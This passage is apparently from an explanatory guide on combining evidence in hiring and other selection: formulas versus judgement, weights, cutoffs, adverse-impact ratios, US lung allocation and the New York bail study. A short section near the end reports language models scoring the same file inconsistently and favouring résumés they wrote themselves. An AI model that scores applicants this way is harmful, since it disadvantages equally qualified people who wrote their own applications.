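Karelaia and Hogarth's data also suggest that people contribute most when they have to find the evidence themselves. In tasks with more than three inputs, average accuracy was 0.62 when people had to work out the values of the inputs and 0.46 when the researchers supplied them. The tasks differed in other ways. People who look for themselves may also pick up information that the researchers never recorded, which would itself be a reason to have people gather the evidence. Experts were no more accurate than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between the tasks, although they were more consistent. Telling people how the inputs related to the outcome helped them improve, but telling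 them how their predictions had turned out didn't measurably help.

### Broken-leg cases

Meehl himself gave the classic argument for letting a person intervene. In his 1954 book, he imagines a sociologist whose equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, and of course he abandons the equation.

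At the invented employer, a recruiter might discover that the applicant with the third-highest score has forged a licence that the job requires. The formula has no input for forged licences because hardly any past applicant had one. The recruiter can verify the forgery, and there is little doubt that it should rule the applicant out. If the recruiter instead feels that an applicant lacks drive, that is harder to verify and it is less clear what should follow, but the feeling may seem just as decisive to the recruiter.

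Because real broken legs are rare, even a perceptive recruiter will see too many of them. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 applicants have one, and recruiters spot 9 of the 10 but also wrongly see one in 5% of the other 990 files. They will make about 59 exceptions, and about 50 of them will be mistakes. The exceptions do more good than harm only if the employer gains more from the 9 than it loses on the 50.

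People also notice a special strength in one file without asking how many other files contain one. Dawes and colleagues describe a test of this at the University of Oregon, where Dawes sat on the committee that admitted graduate students in psychology. He had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected without removing anyone it accepted. The next year he told his colleagues that they would see only applicants who had passed this screen. He secretly included anyone who had failed it but seemed to have a strength that grades and test scores had missed. His colleagues did not notice, and none of them rated any of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of these applicants, someone who had passed the screen had a comparable strength.

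The Oregon test compared the screen with the committee's opinions, so it doesn't show whether the applicants below the line would have done well. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) used questions with known answers. They asked people to pick the winners of a baseball award from past seasons, and told them that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they followed this rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following it. Dawes and colleagues say that when experts adjusted a formula's predictions, they generally made them worse, but admit that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

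If one kind of exception keeps coming up, the employer can add it to the formula as an input. For other exceptions, Kuncel and colleagues suggest that people write down why they departed from the formula's score, so that someone can later check whether they were right.

### Objections to relying on a formula

One reasonable objection is that these studies measure success narrowly. A supervisor's rating or a grade average leaves out much of what an employer or university cares about, and the formula had almost no advantage in predicting academic outcomes other than grades. But nobody has shown that managers using holistic judgement predict the unmeasured qualities any better. An organisation that cares about one of these qualities can ask someone to rate it and include the rating in the formula.

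The samples are also old and mostly small. Of Kuncel and colleagues' 25 samples, 17 date from before 1985, and the newest academic sample is from 1972. The result for training rests on 188 people. Outcomes were typically available only for the people selected, which tends to weaken correlations. Kuncel and colleagues lacked the data to correct for this, but they expect that a correction would widen the gap. Later reviews, by Kreiter and colleagues in 2018 and Meijer and colleagues in 2020, also favour mechanical combination, but they rely largely on the earlier meta-analyses. It seems safe to conclude that a sensible formula will rarely do worse than holistic judgement, but an employer shouldn't count on a 50% improvement for its own jobs.

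A related worry is that a formula may become outdated as jobs change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of a manager's job have stayed much the same for decades, and that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy unless an input that used to predict success begins to predict failure. They knew of no case where that had happened. They wrote this in 2013, and an employer whose jobs are changing quickly has more reason to check its formula. Such an employer can still ask experts to revise the weights, then apply the new ones to everyone.

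Applicants may dislike being reduced to a number. When the Oregon department published its formula, along with applicants' chances of admission at each score, some people complained of "dehumanization". The department thought it more ethical to tell applicants where they stood, and fewer people paid the $25 fee to apply. Publishing the odds helps applicants who have no chance, but not a strong applicant who withdraws because the process feels cold. Studies of predictive accuracy don't measure that loss. An employer that uses a formula can still have managers interview every finalist and record ratings, as long as the formula combines those ratings.

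Evidence that formulas predict grades better does not show who should pursue aims that aren't predictions about individuals, such as building a varied class. Kuncel and colleagues suggest using a formula to reduce a large pool and leaving the final choice to people. Meijer and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly, since most of the remaining candidates will be good.

### Why selectors prefer holistic judgement

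Selectors have been slow to take up formulas. Kuncel and colleagues cite a 1987 survey in which only 2% of people who assessed job candidates individually used purely mechanical methods, while close to half mixed them with judgment. Meijer and colleagues give several reasons. Some selectors don't know the research. Others feel a formula takes away their autonomy and the discussion with colleagues that they value. Some also want to explain a choice as a story about the candidate.

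Many selectors also don't realize they are choosing badly, and experience is unlikely to correct them because feedback comes late or not at all, and they never find out how the people they rejected would have done. The managers at the invented employer choose 20 people from 100 whom the first-stage score has already picked out. Most of those 20 will probably do reasonably well however the managers choose, and the managers will credit some of that success to their own judgment.

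A formula is useless if managers ignore it, so it may be worth giving up a little accuracy to get them to use one. One way to do this is Sawyer's "mechanical synthesis", in which the manager gives each candidate an overall rating and the formula treats it as one more input. According to Meijer and colleagues, adding this rating generally doesn't improve decisions, but it doesn't make them worse either unless the rating gets a large weight, and it leaves the manager some control. They expect lower accuracy if the manager instead sees the formula's total and may change it. Kuncel and colleagues think the most promising way to improve the human ratings is to average those of several people, even if some are less involved and get less weight, because one person's inconsistencies then partly cancel out another's.

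## Setting the weights, the cutoff and the exceptions

An employer that has agreed to use a formula to combine its evidence still has to choose a weight for each input, a cutoff, and the cases that the formula shouldn't settle. The exact weights usually affect accuracy less than people expect, but they can determine whether an applicant near the cutoff passes.

### Putting the inputs on one scale

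Weights mean little until the inputs have comparable units. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares two applicants to graduate school. One has 750 on the GRE, a US admissions test, and a grade average of 3.3. The other has 680 and 3.7. Adding each applicant's two numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7. The grades have almost no influence on these totals because serious applicants' test scores ran from 500 to 800, while their grade averages ran only from 3.0 to 4.0.

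The usual remedy is to standardise each input by subtracting the average for all applicants, then dividing the result by the standard deviation, which measures how far scores spread around the average. A standardised score of 0 is average, and a score of 1.5 is one and a half standard deviations above average.

The invented employer's scales from 1 to 5 only partly solve the problem. If raters give almost everyone 3 or 4 for the application form while test marks run from 1 to 5, the test will separate applicants more than the form does, even with equal weights. Meijer and colleagues still recommend a common scale like this when an organisation cannot standardise scores properly because it has too few candidates or no database of past scores.

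Suppose the employer does standardise, and two applicants compete for the last interview place:

| Applicant | Test | Form | Experience | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 3, 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | **4.0** |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.5** | 2.5 |

Applicant B wins with equal weights, and A wins if the test counts three times as much as each of the other criteria. The order switches when the test's weight passes 1.5 times theirs, so whoever sets the weight needs a reason for putting it above or below that point.

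### Fitted weights and equal weights

One possible reason for choosing particular weights is that they worked best in the past. To find these "fitted weights", an analyst takes people whose outcomes the employer already knows and uses regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate the weights whose totals best match those people's outcomes.

Fitted weights may predict less well for new applicants, since some of the pattern in any small group is chance. Dawes compared fitted weights with equal and random weights in several data sets. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome for four of these data sets. The fitted weights were calculated from one part of the data and tested on another.

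| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | **0.46** |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by students at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by students at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.39 | **0.48** | 0.38 |

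Fitted weights won only for the psychiatric patients. That study had 861 people and 11 inputs, or about 78 people per input, whereas the study of grades had 90 students and 10 inputs. As a rule of thumb, Dawes says that an organisation needs 15 or 20 past cases per input before fitted weights beat equal ones on new cases. (The human figure in the last row is shaky, because only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings.)

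With three inputs, the hypothetical employer would need supervisor ratings for 45 to 60 people, or about three rounds of 20 hires. Meijer and colleagues are more cautious. They say equal weights often do almost as well when the sample is no larger than about 200 and the best weights would be similar to each other.

Equal weights do so well because quite different weights produce similar rankings. Suppose one manager counts the test twice as much as the form, and another does the reverse. If the two inputs are unrelated, the managers' totals still correlate at 0.80. If the inputs correlate at 0.5, as good inputs often might, the totals correlate at 0.93. Accuracy hardly changes when the weights move slightly away from the best ones, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum", a term he takes from von Winterfeldt and Edwards. But two totals that correlate at 0.93 can still select different people for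 the last few places, much as equally accurate models can disagree about one person.

Equal weights can also go badly wrong. Every input must point in the right direction, so that a higher score predicts a better outcome, and a weak input can dilute a strong one. For two standardised inputs, the accuracy of their equally weighted sum is:

accuracy = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2 + 2r₁₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of each input with the outcome, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the inputs. Suppose a work-sample test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, years of experience has a correlation of 0.1 with performance, and the two inputs have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. The equally weighted sum then has an accuracy of 0.6 / √2.6, or about 0.37, so the employer would do better to use the test alone. Fitted weights would give experience almost no weight and keep the accuracy at about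 0.50. *Effects of predictor weighting methods on incremental validity* (Sackett and colleagues, 2017) examines when equal weighting cancels the benefit of adding another input. An employer that plans to use equal weights should therefore be strict about which inputs it includes.

### Random weights and weights set by experts

Random weights help to show how much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) used records from 1980 to 1999 of 847 candidates for management posts at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then overall. Yu and Kuncel ignored the overall rating and drew seven positive weights at random. In one version they applied the same weights to every candidate, and in the other they drew new weights for each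 candidate. They repeated each version 10,000 times and compared the weighted totals with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, earlier sample (195) | Company B, later sample (421) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random weights for each candidate | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Same random weights for everyone | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
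| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Applying the same random weights to every candidate beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run at Company B. In the two Company B samples, the psychologists did little better than a method that changed its weights with each candidate, even though they may have had more information than their seven ratings contained.

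The bottom row overstates the accuracy of those weights, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested them on the same people. They also had to pool the ratings of 23 to 30 psychologists in each sample, because each had assessed too few candidates to study separately. If some psychologists were harsher than others, pooling could make them look less accurate than they were individually. All seven inputs to the formulas were also the psychologists' own ratings.

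Nobody should select real people with random weights, because some sets did much worse than others and an employer can't tell which until it has the outcomes. The employer also couldn't give a rejected applicant a reason for the weights. Yu and Kuncel advise adding up the inputs when nobody knows the best weights. Random weights are still a useful benchmark, since a selection panel that can't beat them should not be combining the evidence.

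Experts in the work can decide how much each input should count, and a formula then applies those weights to everyone. Meijer and colleagues say this tends to give results very similar to equal weighting, so it is hard to justify as a way to gain accuracy. Unequal weights may still make sense when research favours one input, or when they express an organisation's priorities more than its predictions.

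Dawes describes a dispute in Denver in 1974, when the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. The police chief said the new bullets would be better at stopping someone from firing back. The American Civil Liberties Union and others said they would cause far worse injuries. Both sides hired ballistics experts and argued about particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead had policymakers decide what mattered in a bullet and ballistics experts judge how each bullet performed. The policymakers named three concerns: stopping power, serious injury and harm to bystanders. The experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers proposed equal ones, and found a bullet with more stopping power and less risk of injury than the one in use. The City Council and the other parties accepted that bullet.

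The weights mattered less in Denver than the story may suggest, because any weighting would have chosen one of the only eight bullets that were not clearly inferior to some other bullet. The division of work was more useful, and it applies to hiring too. Management says how much it cares about speed and accuracy, and the people who know the tests say what each applicant's results show about that applicant's speed and accuracy.

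| Weights | When they are defensible | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data | The target is sound, there are at least 15 to 20 past cases per input, and the weights have worked on new people | They fit chance patterns, or reproduce a fault in the target |
| Equal | Outcome data are scarce or missing, and there is good evidence for every input | A weak input dilutes a strong one |
| Set by experts | Research supports the difference, or the weights state an organisation's priorities | Experts present a preference as if it were a prediction |
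| Random but consistent | As a benchmark only | Nobody can explain them to an applicant |

### Where to draw the line

An employer needs more than a candidate's total score to decide whom to accept. It also has to compare the error of selecting someone who goes on to fail with the error of rejecting someone who would have succeeded.

Let p be the probability that an applicant would succeed. Let W be the cost of a wrong selection and R the cost of a wrong rejection. If the employer selects the applicant, there is a 1 − p chance of failure, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × W. If it rejects the applicant, the expected cost is p × R. It should select when selecting costs no more than rejecting:

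(1 − p) × W ≤ p × R

Adding p × W to both sides gives W ≤ p × (W + R), and therefore:

select when p ≥ W / (W + R)

If a bad hire costs $30,000 and missing a good one costs $10,000, the employer should hire anyone with at least a 30,000 / (30,000 + 10,000), or 75%, chance of being good. With the costs reversed the cutoff is 25%, and with equal costs it is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either error. A legislature might say that detaining one defendant who would have come back to court is as bad as releasing three who would not. The cutoff is then 1 / (1 + 3), so judges should release anyone with at least a 25% chance of coming back.

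The formula needs real probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the applicants to whom a model gives a 70% chance should turn out well. An analyst must use past outcomes to convert a standardised total, such as 1.5, into a probability. The formula also assumes that each type of error costs the same for everyone, and it leaves out any cost that nobody enters. An employer will count the cost of a bad hire carefully because it pays that cost, but the rejected applicant bears much of the cost of a wrong rejection. This is one reason a data scientist shouldn't set the ratio alone.

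Most selections have a fixed number of places, so the score of the last person to get one replaces this cutoff. When someone objected that correlations ignore the costs of different errors, Dawes replied that a university with a set number of places wants the best applicants it can get, and needs only a good ranking to choose them. The costs then don't affect who gets a place, though they should still affect how many places there are. If an employer fills 100 places and the hundredth applicant has a 60% chance of success, it is acting as if a wrong selection cost 0.6 / 0.4, or one and a half times, as much as a wrong rejection, and management can ask whether it agrees with that ratio.

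At an early stage of hiring, a cutoff based on the costs of mistakes often lets through more applicants than managers have time to interview. Suppose a wasted interview costs $200 and missing a good worker costs $9,800. The employer should then interview anyone with at least a 2% chance of being a good hire, which could be most of the pool. If it rejects 900 people because its managers have time for only 100 interviews, it should not tell them that they fell below a standard. When the number of interviews is fixed, the employer also needs a rule for ties. A lottery among applicants with the same score is easier to defend than letting the software choose by order of arrival.

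A cost-based cutoff can still serve as a minimum. If an employer has 100 interview places but only 70 of the 1,000 applicants meet the cutoff, it can leave the other 30 places empty.

### Comparing selection rates

Once there is a cutoff, the employer can see how it affects different groups. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are women and 600 are men, and the top 100 contains 30 women and 70 men. The selection rates are 30 / 400, or 7.5%, and 70 / 600, or about 11.7%. The selection-rate ratio divides one rate by the other:

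7.5 / 11.7 = 0.64

US federal agencies adopted a guideline in 1978 that generally treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on a group. This employer's ratio is below 0.8, but with 35 women and 65 men it would be 0.81.

A ratio of 0.64 does not prove discrimination, because it doesn't show why the rates differ or whether the score predicts good work. When numbers are small, the difference may also be due to chance. If an employer with 40 female and 60 male applicants picks 3 women and 7 men, the ratio is again 0.64, but a random draw of 10 people would include 3 women or fewer about 37% of the time. For the pool of 1,000, a gap as large as the one in the example would occur in only roughly 3 or 4 of every 100 random draws.

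A ratio above 0.8 does not prove that a procedure is fair either. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the employer interviews 500 people instead of 100. The ratio rises from 0.64 to about 0.82. The employer now meets the guideline with the same scores, inputs and weights, because a difference in average scores affects the ratio most near the top of a ranking. An overall ratio can also hide a low rate for a smaller group, such as older women, and it leaves out people the advertisement discouraged from applying.

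The result also depends on which rates are compared. The rejection rates in the example are 92.5% for women and 88.3% for men, a ratio of only 1.05. When selection is a burden, such as a fraud investigation, the group with the higher selection rate is at a disadvantage. A low ratio is best treated as a reason to examine the target, each input and the cutoff, starting with the input that moves the most people across the cutoff.

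### Publicly set weights: the US lung score

Few employers publish their weights, but the United States publishes the ones it uses to allocate donated lungs. *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies* reports 3,710 new candidates on the waiting list in 2024 but only 3,340 transplants of lungs from deceased donors. Since March 2023, each candidate has received a Composite Allocation Score for each offer, and the candidate with the most points has the highest priority.

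The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national system, sets the weights. Its Lung Committee developed the 2023 score with simulations and an exercise in which patients, professionals and members of the public compared the competing goals in pairs. The network's Board of Directors then approved the result. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, from the federal agency that oversees the network, gives the weights before and after a recent change:

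| Part of the score | Before | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for a year on the waiting list | 25% | 23.6% |
| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25% | 23.6% |
| Biology that makes a match harder (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15% | 14.2% |
| Access for under-18s and people who once donated an organ | 25% | 23.6% |
| Placement efficiency, meaning a shorter distance to the donor hospital | 10% | 15% |

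The two survival figures are predictions, and more data can make them more accurate. Counting them equally is a value judgement that data can't settle, as was giving up to 20 points for being under 18 before the change. Both judgements are explicit in this system.

The Board voted for the change on 20 November 2025. HRSA had found that hospitals and organ agencies were departing from the ranked order more often, and that the rise coincided with the 2023 policy. The Board hoped that favouring shorter distances would simplify allocation and improve compliance, although HRSA says on its own page that the change won't fully solve the problem. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* confirms that the new weights apply.

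Raising the weight on distance from 10 to 15 points out of 100 can change who gets a lung. Suppose patient A has all of the distance points and 60% of the other points, while patient B has 40% of the distance points and 68% of the others. Patient B leads by 65.2 to 64.0 under the old weights, but patient A leads by 66.0 to 63.8 under the new ones, though neither patient's health has changed.

Patients and doctors objected strongly, partly to how the Board made the decision. It used an emergency procedure without first taking the customary public comment, and the Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*. The committee feared that more of the most urgent patients would die waiting. In comments on HRSA's page, two directors of a Florida lung programme argue that older patients with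 scarred lungs often depend on organs from far away, and that hospitals unwilling to travel can already decline distant offers. Another doctor, Neeraj Sinha, points out that the network raised the points for blood type O in September 2023, after transplants for those patients fell, and has now cut them again.

These objections come from people with a stake in the outcome. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reviews early evidence of more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list under the 2023 score, but that evidence concerns the old weights and doesn't show what the new ones will do. Still, the Board could have asked for full modelling of the deaths and the distances before it voted, and the case for treating the change as an emergency looks weak when it was not due to take effect until 7 May 2026. The public could comment until 3 July, and the Lung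 Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says the Board will vote again on whether to keep the change. Rejected job applicants usually have no way to find out that a weight has changed, let alone to object.

### Criteria written for a language model

Instead of setting explicit weights, an employer that uses a large language model may write an instruction such as "Score this applicant from 0 to 100, giving priority to strong relevant experience and clear communication." The instruction serves the same purpose as weights, but nobody can tell from its wording how much experience counts relative to communication. Both the instruction and the model version are still parameters.

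Scores from such models can be unstable. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had language models rate the same machine-written texts repeatedly, and found that the same model often gave the same text different scores. The texts were not job applications, but the order effect that Roy and colleagues found with pairs of résumés points to a similar weakness in hiring.

Instability matters most near the cutoff. Suppose that a model's score for the same file varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 3 points, and that an applicant's average score is 71 against a cutoff of 70. A single run will score this applicant below the cutoff about 37% of the time. If the employer averages four independent runs, that falls to about 25%, and with nine, to about 16%.

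Averaging does not remove a preference that the model shows in every run. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found that language models preferred résumés they had written to résumés by people or other models, even when the content was of similar quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who had written their own résumés. Simple measures aimed at the model's ability to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half. Newer models may behave differently, so an employer should test the model it uses by having it rewrite some résumés without changing any facts and checking whether the scores rise.

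Giving the model a smaller job is safer. The employer can ask it to rate one input at a time against a written scale, then use an ordinary formula to apply the weights. A instruction such as "Give 3 if the applicant has done the main tasks of this job for two years, and 4 if they have also trained others" gives the model much less to decide than "strong experience", which leaves the standard to the model. A recruiter can also check the more specific rating against the file. The model should quote the passage that supports each rating. The ratings may still be inaccurate, but management can again see and change the weights.

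### Changes and exceptions

Whoever is responsible for the goal, usually senior management or a legislature, should also approve the weights, the cutoff and any change to them. A data scientist or vendor can propose a change, but should first rescore a past pool of applicants and show who would have gained or lost a place and how the selection-rate ratios would have moved. A new version of a language model, or a change to its instructions, needs the same check. A vendor that updates its model without notice is in effect changing the selection rules without approval.

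Changes should wait for the next round, because anyone who alters a weight after seeing the scores can work out who it will help. If a fault is too serious to wait, such as a marking error in the test, the employer should correct it and rescore everyone. An emergency procedure also needs a definition of an emergency, a named person who can declare one, and a date on which the change lapses unless someone renews it. According to Sinha's comment, the lung change has a time limit of this kind, set at twelve months.

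Exceptions need as much care as weights, and an employer can write most of them before it opens an application. A usable rule names a fact that someone can verify, the evidence for it, the person who decides, and what follows. For the invented employer, the list might begin like this:

| Fact | Evidence | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test software failed | System log | Test administrator | A new test, with the same time limit |
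| A disability affects how the applicant takes the test | The applicant's request, with supporting information if needed | A trained adviser outside the hiring team | An adjusted test, scored on the same scale |
| A required licence is forged | Confirmation from the licensing body | Senior manager, after hearing the applicant | Rejection, whatever the score |
| An input is missing for another reason | Incomplete file | Administrator, under a fixed rule | A request for the information, then the rule for missing inputs |

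The last row is easy to get wrong. If software records a missing input as 0, the applicant gets an average score on a standardised scale, but a score below the minimum on a scale from 1 to 5. Either might be a reasonable policy, but the choice should not depend on how a programmer stored a blank field.

The rule "Exceptional candidates may proceed regardless of score" is too vague to work, because every manager can find something exceptional in a file they like. A list of specific exceptions avoids this problem but won't cover every case. A recruiter can refer a case that isn't covered to a second person who hasn't seen the applicant's score, and both can record the fact that worried them. If management later adds that fact to the list, it will also apply to applicants whose recruiters would never have noticed it.

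The network also had to decide what would happen to the lung system's existing exceptions when the weights changed. The Lung Review Board can approve extra points for a patient whom the standard score serves badly. The network kept each approved exception at the same percentage of the available points, reducing the points in proportion, so no patient had to apply again. An employer that has promised an applicant a resit, or credit for an unusual qualification, needs a similar rule before it changes its formula.

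## Testing a model against the people who decide now

Once an employer has chosen a target, weights and a cutoff, it still doesn't know whether the resulting model would choose better than its recruiters. It could score past applicants and compare the scores with how well they did the job, but the invented employer has that information only for the 20 people it hired. It never saw the other 980 do the job, just as a court never sees whether a defendant held in jail would have come back for trial.

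This is the problem of selective labels (in machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome). Medical researchers have long dealt with a version called verification bias, as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains. If only patients who look ill get the definitive test for a disease, nobody knows how many of the others have it, so estimates of how well a doctor or a model detects it can be very inaccurate.

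### How missing outcomes flatter a model

Suppose that 100 of the employer's past applicants had changed jobs often. Recruiters hired 10 who had explained that they had been on fixed-term contracts, and 9 of the 10 did well. The employer's database doesn't record the explanation, so a model trained on the hires would predict that anyone who changes jobs often has a 90% chance of doing well. That prediction looks accurate when the employer checks it against its own hires. But suppose only 45 of the 90 rejected applicants would have done well. A model that treats all 100 alike would then be choosing from a group with a success rate of 54%. The model looked accurate because recruiters had used the explanation to choose whom to hire, and they would no longer do so if the model replaced them.

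*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that analysts who ignore what the deciders saw will get inaccurate predictions and misleading tests. More data of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The usual statistical corrections also assume that every kind of person had some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this is rarely true, because people whom selectors find easy to reject never enter the outcome data.

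The problem affects training as well as testing. On a child-maltreatment hotline, an agency learns how a case turned out only if a worker decides to look into the call. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) simulated this kind of missing data, and every method that learned from outcomes became less accurate.

Missing outcomes can also make a model look worse than it is. If recruiters have already rejected all the clearly unsuitable applicants, the test doesn't measure how well the model would have identified them. An employer therefore can't assume that its test overstates the model's performance and adjust the result downward.

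### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found a partial way around the problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of New York City judges who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. The details below come from the 2017 working paper, whose main results are almost identical to the published ones.

The data covered every arrest in the city from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a decision about release. Judges released 73.6% of the defendants in the working sample, and 15.2% of those they released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so the researchers chose missed court appearances as the outcome to predict. They call this outcome "crime", so their well-known result that an algorithm could cut crime by a quarter refers to missed court dates.

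The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record (including earlier missed court dates) and age, but not race. It consisted of gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant has missed court before. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before it. The researchers trained the model on released defendants and tested it on cases kept out of the training.

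About 71% of the time, the model rated a released defendant who missed court as riskier than one who appeared. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a figure like this, where analysts often stop, doesn't show whether the model would improve decisions, because that depends on how good the judges are. A weak model would help judges who released people at random, but even a very accurate one would add nothing if judges already ranked defendants perfectly.

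Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% missed court and 62.7% were rearrested. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and thought that jail did so much harm that the risk was worth taking. Data on a single judge can't show which explanation is right.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing judges who see similar defendants but release different numbers of them. In an invented example, two judges each get 100 cases more or less at random. The lenient judge releases 90 people, of whom 18 miss court. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 miss court. The model is then used to choose which 10 of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Of the 10 it rates riskiest, 6 had missed court.

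| Who decides | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 15 |
| Lenient judge, after which the model jails 10 more | 80 | **12** |

With the same number of people released, there are 12 failures instead of 15. The model jailed only people whom the lenient judge had released, so the court knows what they did and nobody had to guess an outcome. If the model had instead released people whom the strict judge had jailed, the calculation would need outcomes that nobody observed.

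The strict judge did better than chance. Ten people picked at random from the lenient judge's 90 would include about 2 who missed court, and the strict judge avoided 3 such failures. The model avoided 6. With only 100 cases per judge, the gap between 12 and 15 failures could easily be luck, so a real comparison needs far more cases.

In New York, the judge a defendant gets depends largely on who is working that day. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same borough, courthouse and period, and found no sign that lenient judges got different kinds of defendants. They sorted the judges into five groups by leniency. The most lenient group, which released 82.9% of defendants, is the baseline for the other four in the table.

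| Group of judges | Extra defendants jailed (percentage points) | Fall in missed appearances: judges | Fall if the model picks the same number to jail | Extra jailing the model needs to match the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient | 6.6 | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 |
| Third | 9.6 | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 |
| Fourth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 |
| Strictest | 22.3 | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 |

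If judges only applied different cutoffs to the same risk ranking, the stricter ones would also detain the riskiest of the defendants whom the lenient ones release. The stricter group could have drawn all its extra detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third came from there. The rest had lower predicted risk.

The bottom row of the invented example combines a lenient judge with a model, so some of the credit might belong to the judge. Perhaps she is unusually good at noticing warning signs in the courtroom and had already jailed the worst 10. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on people whom the most lenient judges had released, then used it to predict the behaviour of people whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the people they released would have behaved better than similar-looking people released by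 stricter judges, and the model's predictions would have been too low, but they were about right.

### Simulating a change of policy

Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if courts used the model. One version warns a judge who is about to release a high-risk defendant. If judges followed every warning, raising the share of defendants jailed by one percentage point would cut missed appearances by nearly 5%. This estimate again needs no guesswork, but the warnings can only increase the number of people jailed.

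A more ambitious version ranks all defendants by predicted risk and releases those with the lowest risk first. It would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The published estimate is that this approach would reduce missed appearances by 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

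Those figures hold only if the jailed defendants were like the released ones who resembled them on paper. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a gang tattoo that judges can see but the database doesn't record. If judges never release young men with the tattoo, the model will give them the same predicted risk as young men without it. So the researchers tested a worst case. Where the model would release a larger share of similar people than the most lenient judges did, they assumed that all the additional people released would miss court. Even then, the working paper reports a gain of 14.4% fewer missed appearances or 18.5% fewer people in jail, although the rates printed beside those percentages imply only about 7.5% and 11%.

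Some gain remains even then, because most of the estimated fall in missed appearances comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and the court knows whether those people appeared. The evidence is weaker for the claim that courts could empty two-fifths of the cells. Both simulations also assume that judges always follow the model, which real judges don't.

The results by race are better than critics of risk scores might expect. The table shows the simulated results of using the model to jail as many people as the judges did.

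| Release rule | Fall in missed appearances | Black share of people jailed | Hispanic share of people jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model alone | 24.7% | 59.8% | 30.2% |
| Model, keeping the judges' shares | 24.6% | 57.3% | 31.6% |
| Model, with equal release rates for each group | 23.0% | 48.8% | 33.2% |

Using the model's ranking without any limit would have jailed slightly more Black defendants than the judges did. The reduction in racial disparities reported in the study's abstract therefore requires someone to impose a limit on the ranking. That limit reduces accuracy very little, but a legislature or court would have to choose its value and defend that choice in law.

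The researchers repeated the ranking simulation on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large US counties between 1990 and 2009, this time counting rearrests as well as missed appearances. The estimated gains were smaller, at 18.8% less crime or 24.5% fewer people in jail. The national data didn't identify judges, so the researchers could not use them to compare lenient judges with strict ones.

### Aims that the model leaves out

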